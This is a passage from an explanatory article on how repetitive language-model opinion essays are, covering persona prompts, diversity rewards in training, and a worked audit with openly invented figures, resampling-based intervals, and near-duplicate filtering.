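No one has tested this on opinion essays, and the result would depend on which options the model lists. If it lists transparency, fairness and cost as the possible main reasons for every question, choosing among them at random will make essays on the same question differ, but the whole collection will still use only three main reasons.

### Personas, other models and sources

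Yao tested personas on 100 opinion questions with seven models. A single sentence giving an occupation, such as elementary school teacher, produced most of the gain in variety. Adding details such as age and race didn't reliably increase variety, and reduced it in some models. Raising the temperature or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

Using more personas added more variety than describing each one in more detail. A full biography increased the average embedding distance between opinions by only 13.6% when each persona answered once. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of the opinion categories in one group were missing from another. Some of that difference is due to chance, since about 30% were missing when Yao randomly split answers written without personas.

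Personas may change which opinions the essays express, but they don't guarantee varied reasons or structure, as the position-guided essays collected by Kim and colleagues showed.

Using several models adds some main arguments, though the five models in that study still missed about a quarter of the ones humans made. It may add more variety to openings and endings, since Qiu and colleagues found that these differ more between models than content does. Rewording the request doesn't clearly make the models' answers differ more from each other. In the metaphor experiment, four of the five rewordings slightly reduced the average angle between the models' typical answers, although effective rank rose.

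Human arguments and source documents can give a model ideas it would rarely produce on its own. Wright and colleagues found that retrieved web text substantially increased the variety of claims. But combining methods doesn't always help. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports that simply adding diversity prompts to a system that retrieves sources gave unsatisfactory results.

### Rewarding variety in training

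Developers can also reward variety directly. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each request several times and used a classifier to group answers with the same meaning. Each answer's reward was its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differed from it in meaning. If only two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two scores is multiplied by 2/3, and the other two jokes keep their full scores.

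The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B on a test of open-ended requests.

| Version | Distinct answers per request | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| Rewarded for quality only | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| Rewarded for quality and variety | 4.26 | 95.3% |

Rewarding only quality made the wording more varied but reduced the number of distinct answers. Someone who measured only phrases would have concluded that variety had increased. The combined reward increased both kinds of variety and also gave better results on the quality tests.

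Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) object in *Creative Priming* that rewarding an original answer makes it more common, and so less original. They instead trained a separate model to write a short text, called a primer, that guides another model's response. Only the primer-writing model learned from the reward. With primers, an average of 22.8 out of 64 answers were good, different from the model's usual answers, and different from one another. Two methods that rewarded answers directly, including Li and colleagues', averaged 16.4 and 7.6. The primers also increased the number of distinct answers from four commercial models not used in the training.

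Neither study tested opinion essays. Both mainly reward differences between answers to the same request, so a model could earn a high reward while using the same few ideas on every topic. Albalak and colleagues also reward primers for differing from those written for other requests, but they measure the difference by embedding distance, which may miss recurring habits.

### Auditing 1,000 essays

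Suppose a developer has 1,000 essays by one model, five on each of 200 questions, and wants to know how repetitive they are. The figures in this example are invented.

The first step is to draw a sample, because careful reading and human essays are expensive. The developer should sample questions at random and keep all five essays on each. Fifty questions would give 250 essays, with 500 pairs that share a question, whereas 250 essays drawn at random from the collection would include only about 125 such pairs.

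The human essays should answer the same 50 questions, with the same instructions and length limit. Essays published before ChatGPT's release are unlikely to contain generated text, but they rarely address these questions, and the model may have memorised them. Alternatively, the developer could commission new essays from 50 people. Each person would answer five of the questions in a supervised room, on a computer without internet access, so that five different people answer each question. An AI detector can't replace supervision because it misses some generated text. If the developer used human arguments as prompts for the generated essays, the comparison set should exclude the people who supplied them. Otherwise, repeating those arguments would improve the model's results.

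The developer then applies one measure at each level. For wording, the developer first masks the essays' topic words. When comparing human essays on different questions, the developer pairs essays by different writers.

| Level | Measure | Model | People | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Pairs on different questions that share a six-word phrase | 14% | 4% | +10 (6 to 14) |
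| Structure | Pairs on different questions with the same order of paragraph roles | 21% | 8% | +13 (7 to 19) |
| Arguments | Main arguments with no match among the five essays on a question | 26% | 60% | −34 (−43 to −25) |
| Conclusions | Pairs on different questions with the same kind of ending | 26% | 20% | +6 (−2 to 14) |

The first two rows are evidence of cross-topic convergence, and the third is evidence of same-question convergence. The interval in the last row includes zero, so the audit doesn't show that the model's endings are more repetitive than people's. The developer should also compare essays by the same person on different questions to see whether the model repeats itself more than a typical writer does.

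### Resampling questions and checking by hand

The intervals come from resampling questions. A program draws 50 questions from the sample at random, allowing repeats, and includes all the human and generated essays on each. It recomputes the differences, repeats the process 2,000 times and reports the middle 95% of the results. If it draws a question twice, it must not compare the two copies as if they were different questions, because each essay would match itself. Some writers wrote more than one of the human essays, so a second run should resample writers.

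Resampling individual essays would make the results look too precise, because essays on the same question tend to be alike. With m essays per question and a correlation of r between them, the variance of an average is larger than for independent essays by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With five essays and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 250 essays provide about as much information as 83 independent ones. If 40% of the essays end with a compromise, the margin of error is about 10.5 percentage points, compared with 6 points if they were treated as independent.

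People should also check a sample of the automatic labels, including both matched and unmatched pairs, without knowing who wrote the essays. Suppose the program labels 40% of the model's same-question pairs and 10% of the human ones as sharing a main argument. Readers find that 90% of these matches are correct, but 5% of the unmatched pairs also share an argument. The corrected rate for the model is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 39%. For people, it is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 13.5%. The program's errors made the gap look slightly larger than it was, at 30 percentage points instead of 25.5. The developer should check human and generated pairs separately, since the error rates may differ.

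### Removing near-duplicates

One way to respond to a repetitive collection is to delete essays that are almost identical. The table shows how this might change the set of essays on whether a town should charge for street parking.

| Essay | Main argument | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charges hurt low-paid workers | Kept |
| 2 | The same, with a few words changed from essay 1 | Removed |
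| 3 | The same, told through a cleaner's working day | Kept |
| 4 | The same, supported with wage statistics | Kept |
| 5 | Charges free up spaces for shoppers | Kept |

Four of the five essays made the same argument before filtering, and three of the remaining four still do, even though no two have similar wording. Deleting every pair with a fairly high embedding similarity could make the set even less varied, because essays with different arguments on the same question can also score highly. The filter would also miss an outline or ending that recurs across questions, because those essays share little vocabulary.

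### Counting only variety worth having

Instead of filtering, the developer could generate a new set with a prompt that asks for varied essays. Readers who don't know which set an essay came from would then judge whether it answers the question and supports its claim, and check three of its factual statements. Using automatic evaluators is risky because those tested by Kim and colleagues favoured common arguments.

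| Average per question | Original essays | Varied essays |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct main arguments in all five essays | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Essays that pass the quality and accuracy checks | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Distinct main arguments in essays that pass | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The new prompt adds 1.6 distinct arguments per question, but only 0.5 once the developer excludes essays that fail. Geng and colleagues similarly count diversity only among answers whose quality is above 95% of the model's average with a plain request.

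It is best to report the unfiltered count as well, because the filtered one can rise without any increase in variety. When Geng and colleagues compared Qwen models of different sizes on story writing with a plain request, larger models scored higher on filtered diversity only because their stories were more likely to pass the filter. Unfiltered diversity was about the same across sizes, at 5.85 for the smallest model and 5.79 for the largest dense one.
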